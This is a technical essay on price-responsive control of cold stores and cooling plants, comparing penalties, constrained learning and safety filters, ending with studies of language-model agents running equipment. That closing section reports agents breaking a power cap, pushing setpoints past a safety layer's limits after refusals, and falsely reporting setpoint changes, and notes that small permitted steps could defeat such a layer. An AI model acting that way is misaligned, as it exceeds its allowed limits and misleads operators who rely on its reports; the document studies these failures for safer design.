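In the Purdue University study *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) report that almost all previous applications of reinforcement learning to building control handled comfort limits with finite penalties. They also point out that the size of the penalty is arbitrary, since people differ in what they find uncomfortable and the gain from breaking a limit depends on the local tariff.

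*Energy Demand Response in a Food-Processing Plant* (2024) simulates a different design, for a cheese warehouse in Austria. Cheese enters at 80 to 130 °C and cools to around 0 °C, and several months' production in a high-bay store acts as the reserve of cold. Every hour, the learned controller chooses a setpoint between 0 and 5 °C for the existing local controller. Its reward depends only on electricity cost and contains no penalty for warm cheese, so the product is protected by the limits on the setpoint.

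The researchers trained the controller on two years of hourly plant data and Austrian spot prices, then tested it on a third year. It cut energy costs by 17.57% compared with a constant setpoint of 2.5 °C. A conventional optimiser with a perfect model of the warehouse saved 18.65%. Both had perfect forecasts of the day's prices and heat load, which no real plant has.

This design does not allow a setpoint of 6 °C at any electricity price, so the threshold argument does not apply to the setpoint. The design is a counterexample to the premise that harm always carries a finite price. However, it restricts only the setpoint, and the room can still exceed 5 °C if hot cheese brings in heat faster than the refrigeration can remove it.

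The cheese controller also rescales each day's prices so that the cheapest hour counts as 1 and the most expensive as 10. The researchers wanted it to cope with price levels absent from its training data, and it did save money in a test year with much higher prices. Because no hour counts for more than 10, a price spike can never outgrow a penalty. But rescaling also exaggerates small price differences. If prices run from €80 to €82, the €82 hour counts as ten times as expensive as the €80 hour. A designer who added a finite penalty to this reward, and set it too low, would get a controller that let the cheese warm to save €2 per megawatt-hour as readily as €900.

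### Costs beyond the planning horizon

Even a well-chosen penalty works only if the controller counts all of it. The controller adds up costs over a limited period, called its planning horizon, and ignores any that fall after it.

If cooling stops for an hour on a 25 °C day when the 1,000-tonne store described earlier is already at its temperature limit, the store ends the hour about 1 °C too warm. If the plant can then cool it as fast as it warmed, the penalty continues for another hour and its total roughly doubles. The plant must also buy the electricity it avoided earlier. With both costs included, the stop pays only if the price is at least about €1,400 lower in the second hour than in the first, but a controller whose horizon ends with the stop would switch off the plant at any price above about €700.

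The prices of 3 December fall between these figures. The cold weather doesn't change the comparison much, because less heat enters but stopping the compressors also saves less. At the peak-hours price of €787, the controller with the one-hour horizon would have let the store go over its limit. A controller that included the recovery would have kept the store within its limit, since even the day's highest price was below €1,400.

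Jendrischik (2026), in *Strompreise in der Dunkelflaute*, reports that customers on a dynamic retail tariff also faced prices of 90 cents per kilowatt-hour or more for twelve hours that day. A controller that planned only three hours ahead could use up the store's reserve of cold early and have none left for the remaining eight or nine expensive hours. A controller that planned further ahead would save the reserve for the most expensive hours, or start pre-cooling the day before. Day-ahead prices make this possible, but not every spike is known in advance. AER classes South Australia's high prices of 21 and 22 June as forecast, but not the price of A$3,596 in Tasmania on 21 June.

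The cheese controller plans a full day ahead, from midnight to midnight, but its reward gives no value to cold left over at the end. In some training runs the warehouse started fully cooled and ended at its upper temperature limit, so the day's electricity cost nothing. In the example days the study shows, both the learned controller and the optimiser pre-cooled when electricity was cheap and otherwise kept the store close to the top of its temperature range. This broke no limit, but if the power then fails, a store near its upper limit can go only a short time without cooling before it gets too warm.

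Peak-demand charges are the hardest cost to account for within a planning horizon because they depend on the whole billing period. If the example plant runs at 800 kW to catch up after a pause, and this raises the site's annual peak by 400 kW, it adds €84,000 in charges at Langerbein's rate of €210 per kilowatt. An hour without compressors saves about €400 at the German peak price. Sanchez and Cai cite earlier work on commercial cooling in which planning 24 hours ahead achieved at most 78% of the savings available from planning the whole month at once.

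### Would a larger penalty solve it?

According to the table above, a penalty of just over €2,000 per degree-hour outweighs any EU intraday price up to the present cap, at least for a 2 °C violation. An engineer could set the penalty much higher, at €200,000 for example. This mostly works for model predictive control, because the controller has a model of the plant and can calculate how close to the limit it may go. A huge penalty therefore need not stop it from using the permitted range, though it is still vulnerable to errors in the model.

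Reinforcement learning works less well with huge penalties. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. When the penalty for a brief violation is a thousand times the cost of an hour of electricity, the penalties from random violations obscure the small differences in energy cost, and the controller most easily learns to stay far from the limit. Pre-cooling is hard to discover under those conditions because it costs money now and saves money hours later.

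Sanchez and Cai measured this in a simulated office of about 100 square metres, where electricity cost $0.222 per kilowatt-hour from noon to 6 p.m. and $0.077 at other times. They trained controllers with penalties a factor of ten apart and compared their costs with those of a controller that simply minimised energy use. They tried two standard learning algorithms, and the results below are for the one that saved more, over one month. Violations are in degree-hours, converted here from the study's 15-minute steps.

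| Controller | Cost saving | Degree-hours outside the comfort band |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, penalty 0.01 | 26.2% | 39 |
| Learned, penalty 0.1 | 25.9% | 30 |
| Learned, penalty 1 | 9.0% | 1.4 |
| Learned, penalty 10 | 8.4% | 0.09 |
| Constrained learning, neural network | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| Constrained learning, linear | 16.1% | 0.3 |
| Predictive control with a perfect model | 22.5% | 0 |

The other algorithm did worse, saving only 3% at the largest penalty. Predictive control kept every limit and still saved 22.5%, so keeping the office comfortable was not what made the large penalties expensive. Those controllers had failed to learn how to pre-cool properly. (The 22.5% is a ceiling, since real models are imperfect.)

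The study included no price spikes, but its results are still relevant to them. Only the ratio of penalty to price affects which strategy is cheapest, so multiplying both electricity prices by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. In the study, reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.1 increased violations about twentyfold. In the factory simulation described earlier, the price jumped by a factor of 23. The trained office controller would not have reacted to such a jump, because it receives the time of day and the weather forecast but no price. Its behaviour would change when somebody retrained it on the new prices. A predictive controller that reads each day's prices would respond the same day.

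Constrained learning sets a separate limit on temperature violations instead of putting a price on them, and training looks for the lowest cost within that limit. Using simple linear functions instead of neural networks, Sanchez and Cai achieved an average saving of 16.1% with very little discomfort. Compliance was not perfect, because a limit of exactly zero made training unstable and they had to allow a small amount of violation. They also needed more than ten months of training data to get reasonable behaviour. A violation of a third of a degree-hour a month is trivial in an office, but a frozen-food store with no legal allowance would need something stricter.

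### Pricing the stock at its true value

An owner could instead set the controller's penalty for losing goods equal to their value. If the 1,000 tonnes in the example are worth €2 million, losing all of them in an hour costs more than the electricity saved at any price below €5 million per megawatt-hour, and no market permits a price that high. This is probably the best objection to the threshold argument, because it replaces an arbitrary number with one the owner knows.

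That value is hard to spread over degrees and hours because frozen food deteriorates gradually, but its commercial value tends to fall in steps. Half a degree too warm for twenty minutes may cost nothing, but if the food thaws or a buyer rejects the consignment, the whole value is lost at once. A penalty per degree-hour rises steadily and misses this sudden loss. At €500 per degree-hour, ten hours at 2 °C too warm add €10,000 to the controller's costs whether or not the food is still saleable. For the penalty to reach €2 million by then, the rate would have to be €100,000 per degree-hour, which brings back the difficulty with learning.

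A designer can include the sudden loss of stock in the cost function. A learning controller then gets no warning as it nears the threshold, because the reward stays flat until the loss occurs, and training may include too few losses for it to learn where the threshold is. A predictive controller can avoid a threshold whose position it knows. When the position is uncertain, the designer has to give it an estimated probability of loss, and if that estimate is too low, a stop can look worthwhile when it isn't. Stopping for an hour at €994 per megawatt-hour saves about €398, which justifies a risk of up to about 1 in 5,000 of losing €2 million. An owner might accept that risk, though a hundred such hours a year would add up to a 2% annual chance of losing the stock. If the true risk is 1 in 500, each stop saves €398 at an expected loss of €4,000. A wrong tonnage, a warm pallet by the door or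 a compressor that fails to restart could account for the difference between the two estimates.

Market value also leaves out harm to people who don't own the goods. An insurer can reimburse a wholesaler for spoiled insulin, but that doesn't get insulin to the patients who were expecting it.

### Would engineers leave the harm out?

The objection is right about obvious harms. Designers of a cold-store controller are unlikely to forget that food must stay cold, and both studies above include temperature limits in some form. They are more likely to overlook loads that are critical only in some circumstances, such as the forklift chargers and the Texas gas facilities. Omissions can also arise after commissioning, for example if a room that held frozen chips when the engineers set the penalty now holds vaccines.

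The reasons to take the threshold argument seriously come from arithmetic and simulation. Sanchez and Cai simulated one office, and *Energy Demand Response in a Food-Processing Plant* simulated one warehouse. Neither study used its controller to run a physical plant. In the accidents at Portland and Theodore, no software was weighing the harm against a price.

A real case might be hard to recognise, because if the software stopped the compressors by raising a setpoint, every device would appear to have worked normally. Investigators could easily blame the spoiled stock on a refrigeration failure unless they compared the setpoint log with that day's electricity prices.

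## Operating limits inside the controller: what can be guaranteed and what is only predicted

A designer can forbid a harm outright instead of weighing it against the cost of power. Such a rule is called a hard constraint, a limit that no permitted action may break, even during a price spike. How much protection it gives depends on what it limits. Software can always obey a limit on its own commands, such as "never run this pump below 40% speed", because it can check each command before sending it. A limit on the state of the plant, such as "the food stays below −18 °C", is harder to keep. The temperature an hour from now also depends on the weather, the doors, the stock and the condition of the compressors, so the software can only predict whether a command will keep the food cold enough.

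*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds the same divide in grid control. Restricting the actions a learned controller can choose from is straightforward, but the main difficulty in training one safely is keeping the next state within bounds.

It is therefore better to express a requirement as a limit on commands wherever possible. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), a simulation study of cooling plants, includes a case with a chilled-water tank and a charge on the week's highest hourly power. The learned controller cost less overall than the fixed rules, but its peak was 275 kW, barely below the 279 kW of a plant with no tank. A simple demand-limiting rule kept the peak to 209 kW. The charge depends on a single hour of the week, and in 100,000 training steps the controller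 did not learn to connect its earlier decisions with that hour.

A designer can also turn a state limit into a rule about commands by planning for the worst case, as Chen and colleagues do for a cold store with two compressors. The first compressor runs at full capacity all the time. The second may stay off for the next minute only if

$$\rho\,x \;\ge\; q_{\max} - q_1$$

$x$ is the stored cold, $\rho$ is the share of it that remains after a minute, $q_{\max}$ is the most heat that can arrive in a minute and $q_1$ is the heat the first compressor removes. If the inequality holds, the store cannot exceed its limit, even in the worst minute.

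The rule is exact, but Chen and colleagues estimated $q_{\max}$ from one month of readings at an American site, and a hotter month or a door left open could push the actual value above their estimate. They give no method for estimating $\rho$. They also treat all the rooms as a single store of cold, so one room could be too warm while the total looks sufficient.

### The DeepMind, Google and Trane controller

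An older system used both kinds of limit. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane put a learned controller in charge of two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The aim was to use less energy, without taking electricity prices into account.

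Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It did so in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, leaving out any that broke one of 59 limits on actions.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 limited quantities, such as the temperature of the water supply, over the next 15 minutes.
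3. It removed every combination for which the average prediction plus a margin for uncertainty exceeded a limit. The margin was one standard deviation of the ten predictions.
4. From what remained, it usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, counting uncertainty as a disadvantage. In 5% of cases it tried a promising combination it was unsure about, in order to learn from the result.

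The controller could guarantee the 59 action limits, but it kept the 24 observation limits only if the networks predicted correctly. Luo and colleagues had considered penalties instead, but found it very hard to get specific values from the people involved.

A margin of one standard deviation is thin. It measures only how much the ten networks disagree, and all ten can make the same wrong prediction. Even if the true errors followed a bell curve with exactly that spread, a combination at the edge of the filter would break the limit about one time in six. Choosing the combination with the lowest predicted power use from many thousands probably increases this risk. If the networks underestimate how warm the water will get, a combination with too little cooling passes the filter, and such combinations are often predicted to use little power.

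Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. It stayed within the observation limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based one. Some violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

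Matching the old controller was good enough for air conditioning, where the managers tolerated small violations, but it would not be enough for frozen food storage, where the legal limit allows none. The trials also took place between seasons, and the savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high.

The engineers wrote fixed rules for how many chillers to run instead of leaving that decision to the learned model. This is the decision most similar to stopping the compressors of a cold store. The chillers were not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required a two-hour forecast, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

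### How the limits failed

The facility managers could tell whether a situation broke a limit, but they could not list all the limits in advance, which nobody had needed them to do before. The 83 limits came out of long discussions, and some were complicated. For example, the upper bound on one temperature depended on six other quantities, a mixture of sensor readings and values the manager could change.

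Forgetting a limit is dangerous because an optimiser will use whatever freedom it has. Unnecessary limits also caused trouble, and several times they stopped the learned controller from taking sensible actions that the old one took. At other times the limits conflicted, and no combination of settings passed the filter.

Sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the pipe thermometer was accurate. But if it read 2 °F too low, the water was really at 47 °F while the log showed compliance. Drift matters more under an optimiser than under cautious fixed rules because the optimiser tends to run the plant right up to the limit.

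The most serious problem was that the networks learned to ignore the controller's actions. The old controller had used many of the same settings throughout, so its records contained little information about what other settings would do. The networks could predict those records well from the weather and demand alone. But if a predicted temperature doesn't depend on the proposed settings, the filter either passes every combination or rejects every one.

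The engineers found the fault, which ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed, by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew of the plant. They knew, for example, that running two chillers at low demand wastes energy. They fixed the fault by choosing the networks' inputs more carefully and by training only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

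A cold store that has always run at a steady −22 °C also has no records of long refrigeration stops, so a model trained on its data has no basis for predicting how a four-hour stop would affect the food. The missing data has to come from experiments on the plant or from a simulator. Meta trained its data-centre cooling controller in a simulator because learning on live equipment risked unsafe temperatures (*Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024).

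Luo and colleagues also found missing data, impossible readings, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. Their system filled short gaps with earlier readings, which is reasonable for a few minutes. But a thermometer stuck at −22 °C would not show the store warming, however long the compressors stayed off.

### Errors that prices, stock and wiring add

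A controller that responds to electricity prices depends on more data, some of it from outside the plant. Missing or outdated prices mostly cost money. In *Supervised Imitation Learning for Optimal Setpoint Trajectory Prediction in Energy Management*, Wohlgenannt and colleagues (2026) simulated the Austrian cheese warehouse described earlier and found that removing the price from their best model's inputs raised costs by 4.2%. If a data feed silently repeats yesterday's prices, the controller will pause the compressors at the wrong hours, but the food won't spoil as long as the temperature limits still work.

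Wrong prices can do more harm than missing ones. A gap recorded as zero looks like free electricity, so a controller might cool a room of fresh produce as hard as its limits allow. If the controller rescales each day's prices to run from 0 to 1, one bad entry can also distort the whole day. Suppose the real prices run from €80 to €200 and one hour wrongly shows €9,999. Every real price then falls below 0.02 on the new scale, and the rest of the day looks uniformly cheap. Three checks catch most such errors: the date is right, there are 96 prices (92 or 100 when the clocks change), and all of them are within the market's caps.

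Wrong stock records are more dangerous. In the simulated cheese warehouse, 1,260 tonnes of food account for 94% of the heat capacity. If half the food has left and the records still show all of it, the warehouse warms almost twice as fast as predicted. A margin based on disagreement between networks gives little protection because every network receives the same wrong tonnage. The controller can catch the error by comparing how fast the air warms just after the compressors stop with earlier stops at a known tonnage. If the air is warming too fast, the controller can restart the compressors.

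Even a limit on commands can fail to protect equipment if a circuit label is wrong. Software that is blocked from switching off circuit 14 can still cut power to the vaccine refrigerator if an electrician has moved it to circuit 15. Staff can find such errors by switching off each controllable circuit in turn and checking which machines stop, and they need to repeat this after any rewiring.

Predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar weather. At its −18 °C limit, the example store takes in 23% more heat when it is 35 °C outside than when it is 25 °C. A model trained on data from October to March has no examples of afternoons that hot. Its networks' predictions may differ widely in those conditions, which would increase the safety margin, but this is not guaranteed. It is safer to record the range of conditions in the training data and switch to the fallback controller outside that range.

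### When no action is permitted

Sometimes every available action breaks a limit. The plant may be fine, and the problem may be contradictory limits or a faulty sensor. Or the plant may really be unable to stay within its limits, for example because a compressor has failed on a hot day. The software often cannot determine which has happened, so it needs a response that works in both cases.

The 2022 controller handed the plant back to Trane's rules whenever it had no permitted action or had broken a limit by more than a tolerated amount. An operator then had to flip a switch before the controller could take over again. At the Darmstadt factory, Lademann and colleagues let the learned controller resume automatically.

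Automatic return is convenient at an unattended site, but it can let the controller repeat the same mistake all night. A controller with a wrong stock record would let the food warm to the limit, lose control, regain it when the store had cooled, and start again. Requiring an operator to switch it back on limits this to one excursion, but loses some of the savings.

The fallback also has to take over early enough. On a 25 °C day, the example store with 1,000 tonnes of food warms by about 0.35 °C in 20 minutes at its limit. If the compressors need 20 minutes to restart, a handover at −18 °C is too late, so the threshold should be about −18.4 °C or colder. The fallback controller must also work without the data that caused the problem.

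Someone must decide beforehand which limits give way if the plant cannot meet them all. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) builds such a ranking into the reward. The controller receives a large negative reward until it meets the most important limits in order, and electricity use has the lowest priority. The negative reward only discourages violations, even though the study calls the top limits hard constraints.

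For a cold store, a sensible default is to ignore the electricity price, run all available cooling and call a person. This default must not apply if refrigerant is leaking, as happened at Millard. In that case, an independent interlock should be able to stop the plant.

### Limits on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning, the method Sanchez and Cai used for their simulated office, looks for the policy $\pi$, meaning the rule that turns measurements into actions, that solves

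$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t h_t\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

The reward $r_t$ is the money saved at time $t$, and $h_t$ measures the violation, for example in degree-hours above the limit. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and $\varepsilon$ is the total violation allowed. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many possible runs.

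This limit is weak because it applies to an average. An allowance of 0.1 degree-hours a day, averaged over a year, permits 36.5 degree-hours on a single day if there are none on the others. Whether the food spoiled would depend on that one day. Su and colleagues point out that most limits in power systems have to hold at every moment, and that limits on a total may miss some safety requirements.

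The usual training method raises the penalty for violations while they exceed the allowance and lowers it when they don't. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but Su and colleagues class this as a method that encourages compliance without guaranteeing it.

### Checking each command before it goes out

A predictive safety filter leaves the learned controller as it is and corrects its commands. For a cold store, the filter could solve this problem before each command:

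$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} (u_0 - a)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat T_i + m_i \le T_{\max} \;\; (i = 1,\dots,N), \quad \hat T_N \le T_{\text{safe}}$$

The learned controller proposes compressor power $a$. The filter then searches for a plan $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ whose first step is as close to $a$ as possible. The plan must keep every predicted temperature $\hat T_i$ at least a margin $m_i$ below the limit and end at a temperature $T_{\text{safe}}$ from which the fallback controller can keep the food cold. The filter sends only $u_0$ to the plant and repeats the search at the next step. It does not use the electricity price, so a high price cannot loosen the temperature limit.

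Suppose the store holds 1,000 tonnes at −18.6 °C on a 25 °C day, and the learned controller proposes switching the compressors off for an hour. The store would warm to about −17.6 °C. The filter keeps a 0.2 °C margin below the −18 °C limit, so it can let the store reach only −18.2 °C, and it runs the compressors at about 230 kW instead. But if the stock record wrongly shows 5,000 tonnes, the filter predicts −18.4 °C and allows the shutdown, and the store warms to about −17.6 °C.

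The protection therefore depends on the margin covering the real errors. The overview *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) notes that most methods of this kind get their guarantees from robust predictive control, which plans for a range of model errors, or from testing on samples. Computing time has become less of an obstacle. In *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025), an approximate filter ran up to a hundred times faster in a simulated building, but the study leaves to future work the case where the model is uncertain and limits are stated as probabilities.

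*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) proposes a filter that needs no model of the building. It corrects commands using the current room temperature and electricity price rather than predictions. This avoids model errors, but if the plant responds slowly, the filter has to act well before the temperature reaches its limit. Using the price also exposes the filter to the data errors described above.

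Designers must also choose which limit the filter protects. Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, simulated a network that cools many buildings and reduces its power when the grid operator needs help. Their safety layer enforced the power reduction promised to the grid, while comfort in the buildings was only part of the reward. This is defensible when failure means a warm office, but in a food warehouse the same design would let the stock warm to deliver the promised reduction.

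### Refrigeration results from 2025 and 2026

Optimising a refrigeration schedule can take too long for small on-site computers, so Wohlgenannt and colleagues trained faster models to imitate the optimal schedule. They computed the cheapest setpoints for two years of data from the cheese warehouse, assuming perfect knowledge of the future. They then trained various models to predict those setpoints from only the electricity price and the calendar. As in the earlier study, a conventional controller held the warehouse at the setpoint, which was supposed to stay between 0 and 5 °C.

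In a simulated third year, the optimal schedule cut costs by 21.07% compared with a constant setpoint. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, saved 19.33%, and a reinforcement learning controller saved 19.69%. These two controllers kept to the temperature limits within a tolerance of 0.25 °C and saved about five percentage points more than the best simple price rule, which saved 14.43%, also without violations.

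Some of the other imitators did badly. One, kernel ridge regression, broke the limits 232 times and let the warehouse reach 6.69 °C. It had extrapolated beyond its training data and produced setpoints outside the permitted range. Wohlgenannt and colleagues suggest restricting the setpoints of such models to 0–5 °C. Software can enforce this limit on commands exactly.

Even that would not keep the warehouse at or below 5 °C. The conventional controller cools harder the further the temperature rises above the setpoint, and with the study's parameters it reaches full power only when the temperature is 0.4 °C above the setpoint. With a setpoint of 5 °C, the warehouse can therefore settle at up to 5.4 °C under a heavy heat load, or go higher if full power isn't enough. With a second type of neural network, the warehouse reached 5.29 °C for this reason. To keep the warehouse below 5 °C, a designer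 would have to cap the setpoint at about 4.6 °C and provide enough cooling capacity.

The Transformer's clean record is also limited evidence that it is safe. It receives no temperature reading, so it cannot react if the warehouse is too warm, and the conventional controller makes all the corrections. The researchers also tested it on the same simplified warehouse model that had produced the optimal schedules. That model uses a single temperature for all the food, so it cannot represent a warm pallet near the door.

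Chen and colleagues' worst-case planning has also not been tested on a running plant. In their simulation it used 15.4% less energy than a store without pre-cooling when 1% of the stored cold leaked away each minute, and only 3.9% more than a controller that knew the coming heat loads. A British project on industrial refrigeration under variable prices is at an earlier stage. EDRC's *Safe reinforcement learning for demand-response scheduling of industrial refrigeration* reports that the project's algorithms have run only on simplified simulations. The next step is a detailed simulator from CrossnoKaye, which employs one of Chen's co-authors.

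Fallmann, Stanger and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of mixed-integer Model Predictive Control for energy management*, tested their controller in a working food plant for 14 days. It planned heating and cooling 24 hours ahead, while a faster, lower-level controller handled short-term disturbances. On the cold side it switched machines less often under tight temperature limits, and on the hot side efficiency rose by 8%. The aim was to save energy and reduce wear, so the trial does not show how the controller would behave in a price spike.

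### Learned controllers in the field since 2022

Field trials of learned controllers are still uncommon. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had used a real building. In one of the better results it describes, a learned controller ran a building's cooling for two months and controlled the indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy.

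The strongest record of staying within limits comes from a data centre. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that was trained on past operating data and ran for 2,000 hours in a large commercial facility. It saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limit. Luo and colleagues note that cooling demand in Google's data centres is fairly steady compared with other buildings, which makes temperatures easier to predict. They are harder to predict in a warehouse that receives truckloads of warm goods.

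The Darmstadt factory is closer to industrial conditions, and its controller had some limits it could guarantee and others it could only predict. The software guaranteed that a heat and power unit ran for at least three hours by removing the option to switch it off sooner. It could not guarantee the supply temperature, which depended on what the controller had learned in a simulator and fell short at the real plant. Lademann and colleagues had calibrated the simulator against the factory, and over two days its energy totals came within 6% of the measurements. However, several calibrated values were at the edge of their plausible range, which suggests that the model or the sensors were still wrong somewhere.

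## Language-model agents as energy controllers

Unlike the controllers described so far, a language-model agent can read manuals, maintenance notes and instructions in ordinary language as well as sensor values. It calls programs, known as tools, to fetch prices, look up temperatures or write setpoints. Nobody has to build a mathematical model of the plant or design a reward first.

The same flexibility makes the agent harder to predict. An ordinary sentence can have several meanings, and an agent with many tools can do things its owner never considered. Its output can vary between runs with identical inputs. It can also give a fluent, detailed account of an action it never took. Calculations involving prices can also be unreliable. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested a prototype home-energy assistant on 120 requests. Its accuracy was 86% for controlling devices,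 74% for scheduling and automation, and 49% for estimating costs.

### Writing a controller or issuing commands

A language model can help control a plant without sending it commands, by writing or tuning a conventional controller. Engineers test the controller before connecting it, so a failed attempt wastes time but does not affect the plant. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) cite a system in which six agents designed, coded and debugged a model predictive controller for a simulated building. The six agents produced a working controller in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 66.7% for a single agent.

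If the model issues the commands itself, each mistake can reach the equipment unless something blocks it. Jonah and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulated British home with a washing machine, a dishwasher, an electric-car charger and electricity prices that changed every half hour. Over seven days, the electricity cost between £24.63 and £25.00 with agents built on three commercial models, compared with £51.27 with a timer that waited for midnight and £24.10 with the best possible schedule.

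The agents interpreted the task correctly, but an ordinary optimiser using only prices produced a schedule costing £24.62. Letting the language model choose the schedule therefore saved no money compared with having it translate the request into inputs for an optimiser. A person can also check a translated deadline or temperature limit more easily than a stream of commands.

### When requests conflict

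The agents differed much more when a cheap schedule would break a rule. Jonah and colleagues ran 13 scenarios with power limits, deadlines, contradictory instructions, impossible requests and a broken price tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 92% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86%, Qwen-3 in 72%, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Llama-3.3 in 50%.

One rule capped the home's power at 9 kW. The car charger draws 7.4 kW, so running it with either of the other appliances breaks the cap. GPT-4o-mini broke the cap this way in every run. It had produced the lowest electricity bill of the three commercial models in the ordinary week, so an owner choosing among them by bill would have picked it.

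Clearer instructions did not reliably help. When the prompt gave hard limits priority over cost, Gemini's success rate with contradictory instructions rose from 33% to 100%, but Llama's fell from 67% to zero. Qwen-3 and Llama also produced schedules for some requests that no schedule could satisfy. In another scenario, Claude and Gemini correctly stated a 6:30 a.m. deadline but booked a start half an hour too late to meet it, so a model's correct explanation is poor evidence that its command is correct.

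Several of these models are much less capable than current ones, so the percentages probably understate what an agent can do now. The gap in performance between ordinary days and conflicts is still a reason to test any model on conflicts before connecting it to equipment.

### An ambiguous instruction

Suppose the manager of the example cold store types "keep costs down this afternoon, urgent orders tomorrow". The store holds 1,000 tonnes of food at −22 °C, it is 25 °C outside, and the agent may switch off the compressors. Electricity costs €300 per megawatt-hour from 2 to 6 p.m. The sentence is compatible with at least three plans:

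| Reading | Plan | Saved this afternoon | Warmest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost comes first today | Compressors off for four hours | €480 | −17.7 °C |
| Save money, but protect tomorrow's goods | Compressors off for two hours | €240 | −19.8 °C |
| Tomorrow's orders come first | Compressors stay on | €0 | −22 °C |

The four-hour stop breaks the −18 °C limit, which the manager did not mention, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. "Urgent orders tomorrow" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the food must be in perfect condition by morning, but an agent could infer that the stock is about to leave, so the store needs no reserve of cold. That inference would appear to justify the longest stop.

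That plan keeps costs down "this afternoon", but it also causes problems overnight. If the compressors return to their usual 400 kW at 6 p.m., the food stays above the limit for about three more hours. If the weather stays as warm, the food cools only to about −18.8 °C by 6 a.m. If the plant runs harder to catch up, it may set a costly new annual peak.

The agent could ask which matters more. It could also turn the sentence into a short form listing the warmest permitted temperature, the time by which the store must be cold again, the highest power draw and the loads it may control. The manager would correct the form, and a conventional optimiser would plan within those limits. The legal temperature limit should already be in place, regardless of what anyone types. The plant manager who told WHES OS to give production priority had at least said which goal mattered more, which this sentence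 does not do.

### Fourteen runs on a live plant

In an October 2026 study, Joo and Kim gave agents control of real equipment. Their plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, using the kind of commercial machines found in industrial dry rooms. Most runs used GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, and some used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, a measure of its moisture, to between −24 and −21 °C. All eight succeeded within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command. In the other six, the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, to within 0.3 °C either way. Four of these succeeded after about an hour. The two failed runs began with the chamber unusually warm after other researchers' experiments, and in neither did the agent act for long enough to show whether the target was reachable.

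Every command had to pass through a safety layer, a fixed program between the agent and the plant. It checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then checked the size of the step, the total change so far and the time since the last change. The agents sent it 61 commands:

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 36 |
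| Refused: chilled-water setpoint not allowed in this run | 11 |
| Refused: drying-rotor setpoint not allowed | 3 |
| Refused: fan setpoint not allowed | 1 |
| Refused: total change too large | 9 |
| Refused: single step too large | 1 |

The 41% refusal rate does not necessarily show that the agents were disobedient. Joo and Kim had told them only the goal, not which setpoint they could change or by how much, so they had to learn the rules from the refusals. An agent given these rules would probably have made fewer forbidden requests. The run that ended after five refusals in a row is harder to excuse, because the agent kept asking for more change after reaching the limit.

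The 11 requests for the chilled-water setpoint were reasonable engineering, because the plant's notes advise adjusting it together with the supply-air temperature. An agent that understands a plant will try to use everything connected to its goal, so better knowledge can increase the number of commands that need blocking. At a warehouse, an agent that has learned how much the forklift chargers add to the evening peak has a good reason to switch them off, even if its task involves only the compressors.

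Every setpoint change during the runs went through the layer. The layer limited commands but did not predict their effect on the plant. This worked partly because the plant responds weakly. Each degree of supply-air setpoint warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so a total change of 3 °C can warm it by about half a degree. In a cold store, the same checks could let an agent raise a freezer's setpoint in small, permitted steps until the compressors stopped for hours. The runs did not test one of the layer's checks, because nobody else changed a setpoint while an agent was working.

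### What the agents reported

The agents were much less reliable at describing their work than at control. In runs with GLM-5.2, 24 to 68% of factual claims had no support in what the agent had just read. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which took fresh readings at every turn, the figure was 4 to 19%. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes it had not made.

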